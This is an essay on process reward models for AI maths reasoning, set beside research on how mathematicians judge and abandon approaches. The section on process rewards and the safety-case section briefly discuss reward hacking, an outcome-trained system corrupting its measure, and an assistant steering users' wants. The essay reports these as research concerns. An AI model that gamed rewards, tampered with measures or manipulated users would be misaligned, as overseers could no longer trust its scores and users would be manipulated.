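# Process supervision and mathematicians' judgement of promising approaches

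## What process supervision is, and why a correct step can still be a poor one

Process supervision means training an AI model by giving it feedback on each written step of its reasoning. The alternative, outcome supervision, means giving feedback only on the final result. Researchers have developed process supervision mostly on mathematics, where a solution divides easily into steps and a computer can often check the answer.

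Avoiding false steps is only part of what separates expert mathematicians from novices. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld recorded people at work and found that much of the difference lies in which approach they choose and when they give it up. An approach is a way of trying to solve a problem that takes several steps to carry out. It is unclear whether step-by-step feedback can teach a model to judge approaches or would only reward text that reads as if someone had judged them.

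### Grading answers and grading steps

When a language model solves a problem in writing, it produces a series of steps, usually one per line, with the answer at the end. The whole series, including any dead ends, is called a trace, and the model that writes it is called the policy.

Grading every trace by hand would cost too much, so trainers usually build a second model to predict the grade. An outcome reward model, or ORM, scores a finished solution by how likely its answer is to be right. Training one requires only a set of solutions and an answer key. A process reward model, or PRM, scores every step, and an answer key doesn't include grades for steps, so those must come from another source. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps and trained a PRM at OpenAI to predict those labels.

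A PRM is attractive because it locates the mistake. If a solution of twenty-five lines ends in a wrong answer, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the ORM has to learn where from many such examples. Lightman and colleagues had their labellers mark each step up to the first mistake and then stop. Stopping there makes sense because later steps inherit the error, and as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out, it is then unclear what calling one of them correct would mean.

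In practice, the two kinds of reward model can behave more alike than their definitions suggest. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained an ORM only on whether final answers to primary-school problems were correct. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They guess that a model learns to recognise a bad step more easily than it learns to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number.

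### Choosing solutions and supplying rewards

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of PRMs into two kinds, one of which is choosing among solutions. In best-of-N, the policy writes N complete solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's scores for its steps, which estimates the chance that every step is correct.

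A PRM can also score an unfinished solution, which beam search depends on. The program keeps, say, four partial solutions, has the policy propose several next steps for each, scores all the results, keeps the best four, and repeats until the solutions are complete. It never returns to the partial solutions it discards.

The other use is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody has to show the model the right move as long as the reward goes up when it does what its trainers want. A PRM can provide this reward at every step. Uesato and colleagues ran an early version in which the policy proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the program kept the one the PRM scored highest, and the policy then trained on the resulting solutions.

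The danger is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score in ways that have nothing to do with what the score was meant to measure. A PRM is a learned model with blind spots, so it is more vulnerable to this than an answer key is. That is one reason process rewards now mostly play a supporting role. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit automatically checked answers with much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, and treat learned step scores as a supplement for cases where the final result reveals little. PRMs are still widely used, however. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) list verification, search, self-correction and reinforcement learning among the current uses of PRMs.

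### Two true identities

Lightman and colleagues use the problem of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3, to show what a step score can miss. Their policy, a version of GPT-4, solved it in about 0.1% of attempts, and they attribute the failures to the difficulty of choosing useful identities.

The solution that works begins by writing the tangent as sine over cosine and putting everything over one denominator:

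tan 100° + 4 sin 100° = (sin 100° + 4 sin 100° cos 100°) / cos 100°

The double-angle identity, sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, read from right to left, turns the product in the numerator into a single sine:

= (sin 100° + 2 sin 200°) / cos 100°

Now sin 200° is −sin 20°, sin 100° is cos 10°, and cos 100° is −sin 10°. Substituting these and tidying the signs gives

= (2 sin 20° − cos 10°) / sin 10°

The last idea is to write 20° as 30° − 10°. Then 2 sin 20° equals cos 10° − √3 sin 10°, the cosines cancel, and −√3 is left.

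Suppose a solver takes the same double-angle identity and applies it the other way round, to sin 100° itself:

sin 100° = 2 sin 50° cos 50°

This step is equally correct. The expression becomes tan 100° + 8 sin 50° cos 50°, which has an extra factor and an angle no easier to work with than the old one. A solver who continues can write everything in terms of t = tan 50° and reach (10t − 6t³)/(1 − t⁴), still without an error. Someone who notices that three times 50° is 150°, an angle with a known tangent, can then get a cubic equation for t and still finish the problem. But this is hard to see from the formula, and most solvers would probably do better to go back.

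Both openings are correct steps. A step is correct if what it states is true and follows from what came before. The openings differ in promise, which is how much a step raises the chance that a given solver will finish the problem.

Promise has a formal version. The value of a partial solution is the probability that a given solver succeeds from that point, and the advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings about:

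advantage = value after the step − value before it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves the trigonometry problem once in 1,000 attempts from the bare question and once in 50 from the combined fraction. The step to that fraction then has an advantage of 0.020 − 0.001 = 0.019. If the same model succeeds only once in 2,000 attempts after the move to 50°, that move has a small negative advantage, although it is correct. The same move barely affects the chances of a mathematician who sees at once that it won't help and crosses it out. How promising a correct step is therefore depends on who continues from it, so measuring promise requires choosing a solver whose success rate will be used. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls that solver the prover, which need not be the policy being trained.

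An incorrect step may also leave a model with a fair chance of reaching the right answer, because the model can recover from the mistake later.

The PRM successfully picked the printed solution out of 1,860 samples. To do this, it had to recognise that some twenty-five lines were all sound, but it did not have to assess whether combining the terms near the top was a good idea. The large number of samples made up for this, since a policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success on each independent attempt has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,860. Beam search cannot rely on this because it has to choose which partial solutions to keep. A PRM that measured only correctness would give both openings nearly the same score, so noise would determine which one was kept. In reinforcement learning, the same PRM would reward the policy equally for either opening.

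### What researchers mean by a good step

The term "process reward model" (PRM) covers models that score a step's correctness and models that score its value. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note this in a footnote and say they mean correctness. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also scores correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be right given everything written so far, which is value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would reserve the name PRM for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and call those that forecast the final outcome value models. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) proposes a model with separate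 outputs for correctness and value.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues observed that a policy which maximises an ORM's score at each step favours steps that lead to eventual success, while one which maximises a PRM's score mostly favours steps that avoid an immediate mistake. Their labelling rule did take some account of later steps, since annotators were to mark a step as a major mistake if it was false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The move to 50° is not a major mistake under this rule, because it is true and the solver can reach the answer without undoing it.

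Setlur and colleagues argue that process rewards should measure progress and that the usual emphasis on correctness is misplaced. A finding about "process supervision" may be about either progress or correctness, depending on how the labels were produced.

### Two predictions

If step feedback teaches judgement, a model trained on it should get better at choosing and dropping approaches on problems unlike those it trained on. Its step scores should rise without those choices improving if the feedback teaches imitation. The problems have to be unfamiliar because a model can recall what worked before on familiar ones.

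A model that stops making algebra slips will solve more problems even if it picks its approaches exactly as it did before, so a higher rate of right answers doesn't show whether its judgement of approaches has improved. Evidence of that must come from its choices: what it tries first, how long it stays with an approach that isn't working, and what it does next.

The imitation prediction has some initial support. Wrong solutions usually contain many sound steps before the first bad one, so a large majority of the labels are positive. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that PRMs trained on such data learn to reward fluency and local plausibility.

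Two traces that Lightman and colleagues print for one problem, factoring x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4, show that a solution can sound well judged and still be wrong. One begins with reasons for not searching for rational roots. It then reaches (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1), followed by the remark "This looks promising", but almost immediately goes wrong by treating x⁴ + 4 as a difference of squares. The other contains almost no discussion of strategy. It reaches the same two factors, uses the Sophie Germain identity to factor x⁴ + 4, and gets the right answer. A reward for sounding strategic would have favoured the wrong trace, although the PRM did catch the error. Two hand-picked examples prove nothing about models in general.

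The predictions also allow mixed results. Labels for promise might teach a model something about approaches even if labels for correctness do not, and a model might learn to choose well without learning when to stop.

### The safety case and what approval tracks

The safety argument for process supervision came before there was much evidence for the method. Stuhlmüller and Byun set it out in a 2022 post, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They argued that a system trained on outcomes learns to score well on some measure of the outcome, and that if it becomes capable enough, the easiest way to do that may be to corrupt the measure. They preferred to reward actions that look good to a human supervisor before anyone knows the results.

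Uesato and colleagues made a related point about tampering. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction has an incentive to steer them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If people grade each action on its own, later changes in what users want don't increase the assistant's reward. The researchers presented this as a motivation that still needed testing. They did measure how often models reached the right answer by bad reasoning, as in one solution that gets a sum about face masks right while stating that "there are 2 days in a day". A model trained only on final answers and one trained to imitate human solutions gave wrong answers at similar rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among right answers, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a faulty step, against 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a good deal, so the exact gap is uncertain.

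Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, rather than using outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same argument to the public. The safety claim rests more on argument than on experiment, since the team trained reward models but did not train a policy against them.

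Process supervision depends on people's approval of individual steps, and so on what that approval tracks. A rater who checks one line at a time will correctly accept sin 100° = 2 sin 50° cos 50° whether or not it helps solve the problem. A model that learns from such approval may well write reasoning that people can follow and check, which helps them find its mistakes. But Ought most wanted help with long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, where there is often no answer to check against. In these areas, a supervisor who can only confirm that each line is sound may approve a long piece of work that had no chance of succeeding.

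## How expert mathematicians choose and abandon approaches, and whether coaching teaches it

Mathematicians repeatedly decide whether to continue with an idea or drop it. Few of these decisions appear in the finished proof, so researchers who study them have to watch people work. Much of this research goes back to Alan Schoenfeld, who was excited by George Pólya's problem-solving advice when he came across it in 1974 as a young mathematician. But professors who coached students for the Putnam exam, a hard competition for American undergraduates, repeatedly told him the advice was of little or no use. According to Selden and Selden's review for the Mathematical Association of America, he set out to discover why, and eventually filmed students solving problems in pairs.

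### Knowing something and using it

Schoenfeld explained success and failure in solving mathematical problems with four components. Resources are the facts and procedures a solver knows. Heuristics are general strategies, such as working backwards or trying an easier problem first. Control covers the solver's decisions about what to try, what to watch for and when to stop. Beliefs are the solver's ideas about what doing mathematics involves. *Learning to think mathematically* (Schoenfeld, 1992) adds a fifth component, the practices people pick up from a mathematical community.

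An observer can't easily tell a failure of resources from a failure of control. In one of Schoenfeld's problems, students must construct a circle that is tangent to two intersecting lines and touches one of them at a given point P. A student who never thinks of looking for congruent triangles, the usual approach, may not know the technique, or may know it and have overlooked it. Only the second could be a failure of control. Schoenfeld therefore lists what each solver believes, including false beliefs. A student who is sure that the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle lies where the medians meet (it doesn't) can manage her work sensibly and still reach a wrong answer.

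Beliefs also affect control. Schoenfeld asked students in twelve high school classes how long someone should work on a problem before knowing that it is impossible, and their average answer was about 12 minutes. Students who think this will stop early on problems they could have solved. Giving up on a problem is a different decision from giving up on an approach, so a student can do the first too early and the second too late. In Schoenfeld's recordings, students typically stay with a bad approach for far too long.

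### What the recordings show

To compare attempts, Schoenfeld divides each recording into six activities: reading the problem, analysing it, exploring, planning, implementing a plan and verifying the result. He then charts the solver's activity minute by minute.

Schoenfeld has more than a hundred recordings of college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems. In a typical attempt, two students read the problem, quickly picked an approach and pursued it for the rest of their twenty minutes, despite clear signs that they were making no progress. The chart of their attempt is nearly empty because they did little else. When asked afterwards, they couldn't say how the approach would have helped with the original problem. About 60% of the attempts follow this pattern.

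Choosing an approach quickly and sticking with it is reasonable on familiar problems. On a unit test about quadratic equations, the student already knows to use the quadratic formula, and reconsidering it would waste time. The habit does harm on unfamiliar problems, where the first choice is often wrong and a student who never reconsiders a wrong choice will fail.

Schoenfeld contrasts these students with a mathematics faculty member who worked on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem. He kept commenting on his progress, at one point remarking that he didn't know where to start and then analysing the problem for two more minutes. He came up with many ideas that would have led nowhere, but dropped them. He began with fewer of the relevant facts and procedures at hand than most of the students Schoenfeld recorded working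 on the same problem, but he solved it, unlike the vast majority of them.

That makes it difficult to attribute his success to knowledge of the topic. However, the chart shows one person solving one problem. Schoenfeld says it is fairly typical of experts, but other studies of mathematicians only partly support this claim.

Schoenfeld also takes seriously a rival explanation of expertise, that experts rely on recognising familiar patterns. Chess masters can rebuild a position from a real game after a brief look, but do no better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random. Psychologists concluded that masters recognise some 50,000 familiar configurations and respond to them automatically. Much of what looks like strategy in mathematics may also be recognition, with experts picking a good approach mostly because they have seen a similar problem before. Schoenfeld replies that recognition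 explains how experts handle familiar problems, but that chess masters and mathematicians both do a good deal of deliberate strategic thinking at the limit of their abilities. If he is right, judgement has to be tested on unfamiliar problems.

### Trying an approach in the imagination

Marilyn Carlson and Irene Bloom looked more closely at how mathematicians choose approaches. For a 2005 paper, they observed eight research mathematicians and four doctoral candidates solving four problems. According to Savic (2015), in *On Similarities and Differences Between Proving and Problem Solving*, the framework they built from these sessions has four phases: orienting oneself, planning, executing and checking.

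Carlson and Bloom often saw a smaller cycle within the planning phase. The solver conjectured an approach, imagined how it would play out, and evaluated it, sometimes repeating the cycle several times before carrying anything out. Solvers asked themselves whether an approach would lead to what they wanted and how efficient it would be.

One of the four problems illustrates what a solver might imagine before trying an approach. A square sheet of paper with an area of 3 square inches is white on the front and black on the back. Someone folds one corner in along the diagonal until the visible surface is half white and half black. How far is the corner from the fold? A solver might think of setting up coordinates and writing an equation for the fold line. That would work, but imagining the steps might prompt the solver to look for a shorter method. If the folded triangle has area T, it shows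 T of black. The fold turns over T of white and covers another T, leaving 3 − 2T visible. Setting this equal to T gives T = 1. The triangle is half of a square cut along its diagonal, so its area equals the square of its height, and the corner lies 1 inch from the fold.

In this case, both approaches consist of correct steps and would reach the answer. During planning, the solver judges how promising each one is and how much work it would take, before writing any steps.

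The solvers usually planned, executed and checked several times on one problem, rather than simply choosing a good approach at the start. Their knowledge mattered throughout, because when solvers did not understand the concepts, their monitoring of their own work was misguided. All twelve had advanced training, so the study cannot establish that novices skip the cycle of imagining and evaluating. It also does not measure how often the mathematicians' predictions about an approach were right, which other researchers have tested directly.

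The cycle may be silent, which makes judgement harder to learn from written work. Savic recorded one mathematician asking aloud whether a certain kind of object would have to be a group, saying nothing for 13 seconds, and then deciding that it wouldn't. Savic coded the silence as imagining, but there is no record of what the mathematician thought during it. Some signs of thinking may be physical. Scientific American's *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings* describes research by Tyler Marghetis and co-authors, who found a tipping point in mathematicians' activity at the board shortly before a discovery.

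### Getting stuck and getting out

Savic wanted to record the parts of the work that a supervised session misses. He gave nine mathematicians and five graduate students a set of notes to work through, with no time limit, using pens that recorded their writing and speech. They had little trouble with most of the theorems, but six of the nine mathematicians got stuck at some point on the twentieth, that a commutative semigroup with no proper ideals is a group. Only two of the five students attempted it.

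A semigroup is a set with a multiplication in which the grouping of the factors doesn't matter. It is commutative if their order doesn't matter either. A group is a semigroup that also has an identity, which is an element that behaves like the number 1, and an inverse for every element. An ideal is a non-empty part of a semigroup that contains the product of any of its members with any element of the semigroup. It is proper if it is smaller than the whole semigroup.

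The usual proof starts by multiplying any element g by every element of the semigroup S. The products form an ideal, written gS, and since S has no proper ideals, gS must be all of S. So g is one of the products, and ge = g for some element e. Every element of S is g times something, so e leaves every element unchanged and is the identity. Since e is also g times something, g has an inverse.

A topologist whom Savic calls Dr. G wrote down the theorem at 7:02 one morning and stopped two minutes later for breakfast and a walk. He returned at 8:07 with an idea. He wrote that gS = S, began to deduce that g has an inverse, and paused for 32 seconds with the equation half written. Then he crossed out the whole proof. An inverse only makes sense if there is an identity, and he noted that he needed one and did not have it. Next he asked himself why having no proper ideals should force an identity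 to exist, and considered whether he could construct a counterexample.

The usual proof depends on the equation gS = S, which he had just crossed out. Labellers like those used by Lightman and colleagues would accept that equation and reject the line about the inverse, but their labels wouldn't show that the equation was worth returning to. Dr. G's note about the missing identity does point back to the equation, because it identifies what the next attempt has to supply.

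The graduate student, L, also corrected himself, but mostly with small repairs to notation and wording. He kept the same main idea, supposing that there is no identity, for most of the 41 minutes he spent on the theorem. He did not question whether the theorem was true.

Savic counts 22 instances of monitoring for Dr. G and 13 for L, but these totals don't show that the expert monitored more often. Dr. G's work spanned more than three hours, including breaks and some time on later questions, so L's rate per minute was higher. L also wrote in silence, which left Savic with less to count. Savic puts more weight on the quality of the monitoring, where the contrast is clear, although the comparison involves only two people.

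He also had to guess what happened during the breaks, and he coded every break as planning because participants almost always came back with an idea to try. That is reasonable, but it puts deliberate planning on a walk in the same category as an idea that surfaces while the solver is thinking about something else.

### Why a doctorate is not enough

Thomas DeFranco's research suggests that developers who hire people with mathematics doctorates to label steps would not reliably get good judges of approaches. In his pilot study of eight mathematicians with PhDs, many neither solved the problems nor managed their work in the way Schoenfeld had described in experts. At Schoenfeld's suggestion, DeFranco repeated the study with two groups of eight men, which Selden and Selden describe in detail. The first group had national or international reputations, included past presidents and vice-presidents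 of the main American mathematical societies, and had published 836 articles between them. The second group were working mathematicians with doctorates who had published 132 articles between them but had no comparable honours.

Each man thought aloud while working on four problems, taking as long as he liked. The eminent group succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, and the other group in 7 of 32.

One problem was to prove that if a side of a triangle is shorter than the average of the other two, then the angle opposite it is smaller than the average of the other two angles. Because the angles add up to 180°, this amounts to showing that the angle is under 60°. The law of cosines gives a short proof:

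cos A = (b² + c² − a²) / 2bc

Replacing a with the larger quantity (b + c)/2 makes the right-hand side smaller, and what remains simplifies to

(3b² + 3c² − 2bc) / 8bc

Since b² + c² is never less than 2bc, this is at least 1/2. So cos A is greater than 1/2 and the angle is less than 60°. Someone who has forgotten the law of cosines can start from the law of sines and finish with half-angle formulas. Some men in both groups couldn't recall such facts, but forgetting them held back only the less eminent group.

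DeFranco judged that the eminent mathematicians made better control decisions in 22 of their 32 attempts. They sometimes wandered, but in ways that helped. In 17 of 32 attempts, the other group avoided the wild goose chases that students go on but failed to make good use of what they knew. He concluded that both groups were experts in the content, but only the eminent group were experts in problem solving.

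Better control can't account for the whole gap, because at least seven of the eminent group's 29 solutions came in attempts where DeFranco did not credit them with it. Mathematicians with professional honours also differ from their peers in other ways, perhaps in persistence or in the range of problems they have met, and sixteen men are a small sample. Still, a gap of 29 to 7 is large, and all sixteen would qualify as expert labellers by the usual standard. Members of the second group could presumably check whether a line follows from the one before, but they had trouble deciding what to do with it.

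In *The nature of control in the problem-solving process*, McGivney-Burelle (1999) asked mathematicians with PhDs at research institutions to think aloud while working on four problems, two of which shared an underlying structure. They misidentified the problem's structure in about half of their attempts, and none of them noticed that two problems shared one. This counts against the idea that experts choose approaches well because they immediately recognise the kind of problem. She found no significant link between identifying the structure and either solving the problem or controlling the work efficiently, though such a small interview study may have missed a weak link.

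### A proof in public

When several people work on a problem together, they have to put more of this reasoning into words. In the Polymath projects, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2009, anyone can contribute to a proof by commenting on a blog. *Seventy four minutes of mathematics* (Pease and Martin, 2012) analysed a small example, the third Mini-Polymath, in which participants worked on an International Mathematical Olympiad problem.

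The problem concerns a finite set of points, no three of them on a line. A line through one point turns clockwise until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The task is to choose a starting point and line so that every point becomes a pivot infinitely often. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) reports that 27 people solved it in 74 minutes with 174 comments. A third of the comments mainly gave or discussed examples, 20% made conjectures and 10% introduced concepts. Only 14% were mainly about proof.

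The examples helped participants judge approaches. Early on, several people pictured the line as extending from the pivot in only one direction, like a windmill's sail, and found counterexamples to the statement they were supposed to prove. A triangle with a point in the middle exposed the misreading. One participant found that a badly chosen line can circle the outermost points forever without reaching the others, and asked whether anyone knew of a different kind of failure. Another concluded that the starting position had to avoid this, and suggested setting the outer points aside and using induction. The standard solution starts from a line that divides the remaining points as evenly as possible, and the line keeps this balance as it turns.

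A request for another example is neither true nor false, so correctness labels don't apply to it. But in this discussion, such a request may have influenced people's direction more than many true statements would have.

The percentages are uncertain. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018), a later analysis of the same discussion, counts 147 comments, including those made after the proof had appeared, and divides them almost equally among the five categories, with examples at about 20%. By either count, proof takes up a minority of the discussion. Judgement was also easier than it is in research, because participants knew that the problem had a solution and needed no advanced mathematics, so nobody had to decide whether to abandon it. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on a much larger collaboration, describes the Mini-Polymaths as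 more of a social event than genuine research.

### Why Pólya's advice did not work

Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) was the best-known attempt to teach students how experts solve problems. He recommended strategies such as using an analogy, solving a related problem, working backwards and looking at special cases. Mathematicians recognise these strategies from their own work, but early evidence that they could be taught was weak. Schoenfeld cites experiments from 1967 and 1973 in which students failed to carry the strategies over to new areas of mathematics. Other studies found that students who used more heuristics did only slightly better on tests.

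Schoenfeld argues that Pólya described the strategies well enough for someone to recognise them but not for a beginner to carry them out. He shows this with three problems that can all be solved with the strategy "try special cases".

The first problem is to find a formula for the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n + 1)!. The useful special cases are n = 1, 2 and 3, which give 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24. These values fit the formula 1 − 1/(n + 1)!, which can be proved by induction.

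In the second problem, two polynomials have the same coefficients in opposite orders, and the solver has to find how their roots are related. Trying degrees 1, 2 and 3 in turn can lead a student into a fruitless search. It is better to pick a polynomial that factors easily, such as (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2), whose reverse is (x + 2)(4x + 1)(3 − 2x). The first has roots −1/2, −4 and 2/3, and the second has roots −2, −1/4 and 3/2, which are clearly their reciprocals.

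The third problem is to determine whether a sequence converges if each term is the average of the two before it. A helpful special case starts with 0 and 1. The next terms are 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 11/16, which approach 2/3. This makes it easier to see that, in general, the limit lies two-thirds of the way from the first starting number to the second.

"Try special cases" names at least three different strategies, and Schoenfeld thinks one could find a dozen more. There is evidence that students can learn to use these narrower versions. But Selden and Selden point out that a list of every specific version of every strategy would be too long to teach or learn. A student with a long list also has to decide which strategy to use. Turning heuristics into precise procedures therefore makes each one easier to use, but leaves much of the problem of control unsolved.

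Schoenfeld criticises the way textbooks teach problem-solving strategies. They show a strategy, such as computing the first few cases and guessing the pattern, then set exercises that call for it and test students on it. He argues that this reduces heuristics to "mere algorithms". Students can tell from the chapter heading which strategy to use, so they don't practise choosing one, and they could score full marks without knowing when the strategy is worth trying. A model trained on problems that all reward the same first step could likewise learn to take that step without learning when it is worth trying.

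### Three questions, asked for a semester

In Schoenfeld's college course, students spent about a third of class time working on problems in groups of three or four. He walked around the room and could stop at any group to ask what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help them. The second question was about how the work fitted into the solution, and the third was about what they would do with the result.

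Early in the term, students usually couldn't answer. Because he kept asking, they started to prepare answers in advance, and by the end of the term they were discussing these matters out of habit.

Schoenfeld's coaching is perhaps the closest human precedent for process supervision, because he responded to students' work before they reached an answer. But he asked mostly about whether their approach was promising. A student who had correctly rewritten sin 100° as 2 sin 50° cos 50° could tell him exactly what she had done and still be unable to say how it helped. His questions also left students to evaluate the step themselves, whereas a process reward model evaluates it for the policy. He could ask these questions without knowing whether the students' approach would work.

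Before the course, students quickly picked an approach and never reconsidered it in about 60% of recorded attempts. After the course, this fell to fewer than 20%. Schoenfeld says that students also became more successful at solving problems. He charts one pair who began with an unfounded assumption and noticed it within a few minutes. Their second choice was also bad, and led to eight and a half minutes of complicated computation. Then one of them said they weren't getting anywhere and should start again, and they soon found a solution after doing so.

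These students didn't choose well, at least at first, but they had become better at abandoning approaches that weren't working, which gave them time to find one that did. The fall from 60% to 20% is therefore stronger evidence that they improved at stopping than that they improved at choosing.

It also comes from how the students worked. The recordings suggest that they didn't merely learn to satisfy the teacher with good explanations in class while solving problems as before. Their success rate rose, which one wouldn't expect if becoming less stubborn had made them drop good approaches too early.

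Whether the three questions caused the change is much less certain. Schoenfeld mentions no comparison group when he reports the result. The questions were only one part of the teaching. His students had also spent a semester on unfamiliar problems, and practice alone might have taught them that a first idea often fails. The 60% figure comes from a collection that includes high school students, while the later recordings are of people who had taken his college course, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

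Selden and Selden describe another part of Schoenfeld's teaching. On the first day of one course, he asked whether it is always possible to construct a square inside a triangle with all four corners on the triangle's sides. Students suggested replacing the square with a rectangle or a circle, and he went through these ideas with the class and explained where they ran into difficulty. He then proposed relaxing a condition. Rectangles are easy to fit, and as they change gradually from short and wide to tall and narrow, one of them must be a square. This proves that the square exists but doesn't show how to construct it, which the class left for the next session. Schoenfeld had chosen the problem knowing which ideas students tend to offer and where each would lead. His students watched an expert evaluate approaches for weeks, and may have learned as much from this as from the questions.

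To separate these influences, a researcher would have to give a second group the same problems, teacher and hours, but not the three questions. The person scoring the recordings would also have to be unaware of which group each one came from.

### What happened in schools

In the late 1980s, Frank Lester, Joe Garofalo and Diana Kroll tried something similar with younger students, in one regular and one advanced seventh-grade class. As Schoenfeld describes the project, the teacher monitored the students' work, encouraged them to talk about how they were managing it, and modelled good decisions at the board. This took 16.1 hours over 12 weeks, a little over a third of the mathematics lessons in that period.

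The researchers concluded that students develop control together with an understanding of the mathematics, and that teaching it works best within a particular subject. Students also needed to attempt many types of problem over a long period. The teacher found it hard to keep up the roles of monitor, helper and model, especially when students were struggling with the basic material. These conclusions fit what Carlson and Bloom saw in mathematicians, whose monitoring depended on their understanding of the concepts. They suggest that teaching judgement as a general skill, separate from content, is unlikely to work.

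An earlier, far larger project by Randall Charles and Lester involved several hundred fifth- and seventh-grade students in more than 40 classrooms and lasted a full school year. Lester (2013), in *Thoughts About Research On Mathematical Problem-Solving Instruction*, says that the students who received the teaching benefited greatly on several components of problem solving. But the researchers could not observe the classrooms systematically, and they could not tell which of the ten teaching actions in the package mattered or whether students had become better at dropping bad approaches.

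Looking back over four decades of such work, Lester still thinks that monitoring one's own thinking is one of the main forces behind successful problem solving, but says that researchers know "almost nothing" about what teachers should do to develop it. He includes his own studies and Schoenfeld's in this judgement, and says that they offered suggestions with too little evidence. Schoenfeld was more optimistic in 1992, when he wrote that explicit coaching can teach these skills. He also called the two projects problematic "existence proofs", carried out by experienced researchers who had time that ordinary teachers lack. Schoenfeld's recordings show that students can change how they work within a semester, but Lester objects that nobody had isolated what changes them.

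The two sides of this literature also disagree about how much a coach has to know. The mathematics educator Hugh Burkhardt, whom Schoenfeld quotes, says that a teacher must see where each student's approach leads and whether it may be fruitful. DeFranco's second group might not have met that standard. Lester thinks that teachers need to be experienced at solving problems but not expert, much as a good basketball coach need not have been a great player. Lester may well be right about coaches who ask a student how a step will help, but a labeller who has to score the step's promise must make the kind of judgement Burkhardt describes.

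## How accurately people and models judge in advance which approach will work

A labeller who scores a step's promise is making a forecast, and a model trained on those scores can learn no more about promise than the forecasts contain. Pooling many labellers' scores cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. So it matters how often mathematicians, or models acting as judges, correctly predict whether an approach will work. Researchers have rarely measured this, and most studies that seem relevant measure something else.

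People use words like "judgement" and "taste" for at least four abilities: telling whether an argument is valid, whether a proof is good (clear or illuminating, say), whether a result is interesting, and whether an unfinished approach will succeed. Someone good at one may not be good at another. An ugly calculation may be the most likely way to prove a fascinating theorem. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein and Ashton, 2023) quotes Henri Poincaré's comparison between a reader who only checks the logic and a spectator at a chess game who only knows how the pieces move. The spectator can tell that every move is legal but not why the player chose it.

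### Valid proofs and good proofs

Mathematicians judge validity well when the mistake is clear. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and academic mathematicians as they decided whether arguments were valid. According to van Bommel's *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), every mathematician rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, while the undergraduates did so about half the time. The two groups did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable. Van Bommel also describes a course in which students reviewed each other's proofs and passed 38% of the 52 incorrect drafts as correct.

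Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, showed 109 research mathematicians a purported proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it kept to their answer after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they seem to have had a different standard for what counts as a proof rather than to have simply overlooked the flaw.

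There is even less agreement about quality. For *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Inglis and Andrew Aberdein had mathematicians rate one proof for its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and found widespread disagreement on all four. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) assume such disagreement when they compare models' solutions to 382 competition problems. They measure properties such as how much of the text could be cut without changing the argument, and for most of these properties they don't say whether a higher or lower score is better. Most of the measures correlate only weakly with how often a model is right. The researchers compare only correct solutions, because models that fail to solve a problem often produce wrong proofs that look elegant, which would have raised the weaker models' scores.

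### Feeling close to a solution

The classic experiment on unfinished work asked people about their own. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, gave volunteers two sorts of problem. Some were routine algebra. Others were insight problems, which usually yield only when the solver sees them in a new way. A well-known example has a prisoner escape from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs, by dividing it in two and tying the halves together. (He splits it lengthwise.)

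Every 15 seconds, the volunteers rated how close they felt to the answer, on a scale from cold to hot. The ratings rose fairly steadily on algebra problems but stayed mostly flat on insight problems until people found the answer. The volunteers had also predicted beforehand which problems they would solve. These predictions had some predictive value for algebra and practically none for insight problems, where people were also the most overconfident. How often other people solved a problem was a better guide to whether a given person would solve it than that person's own prediction.

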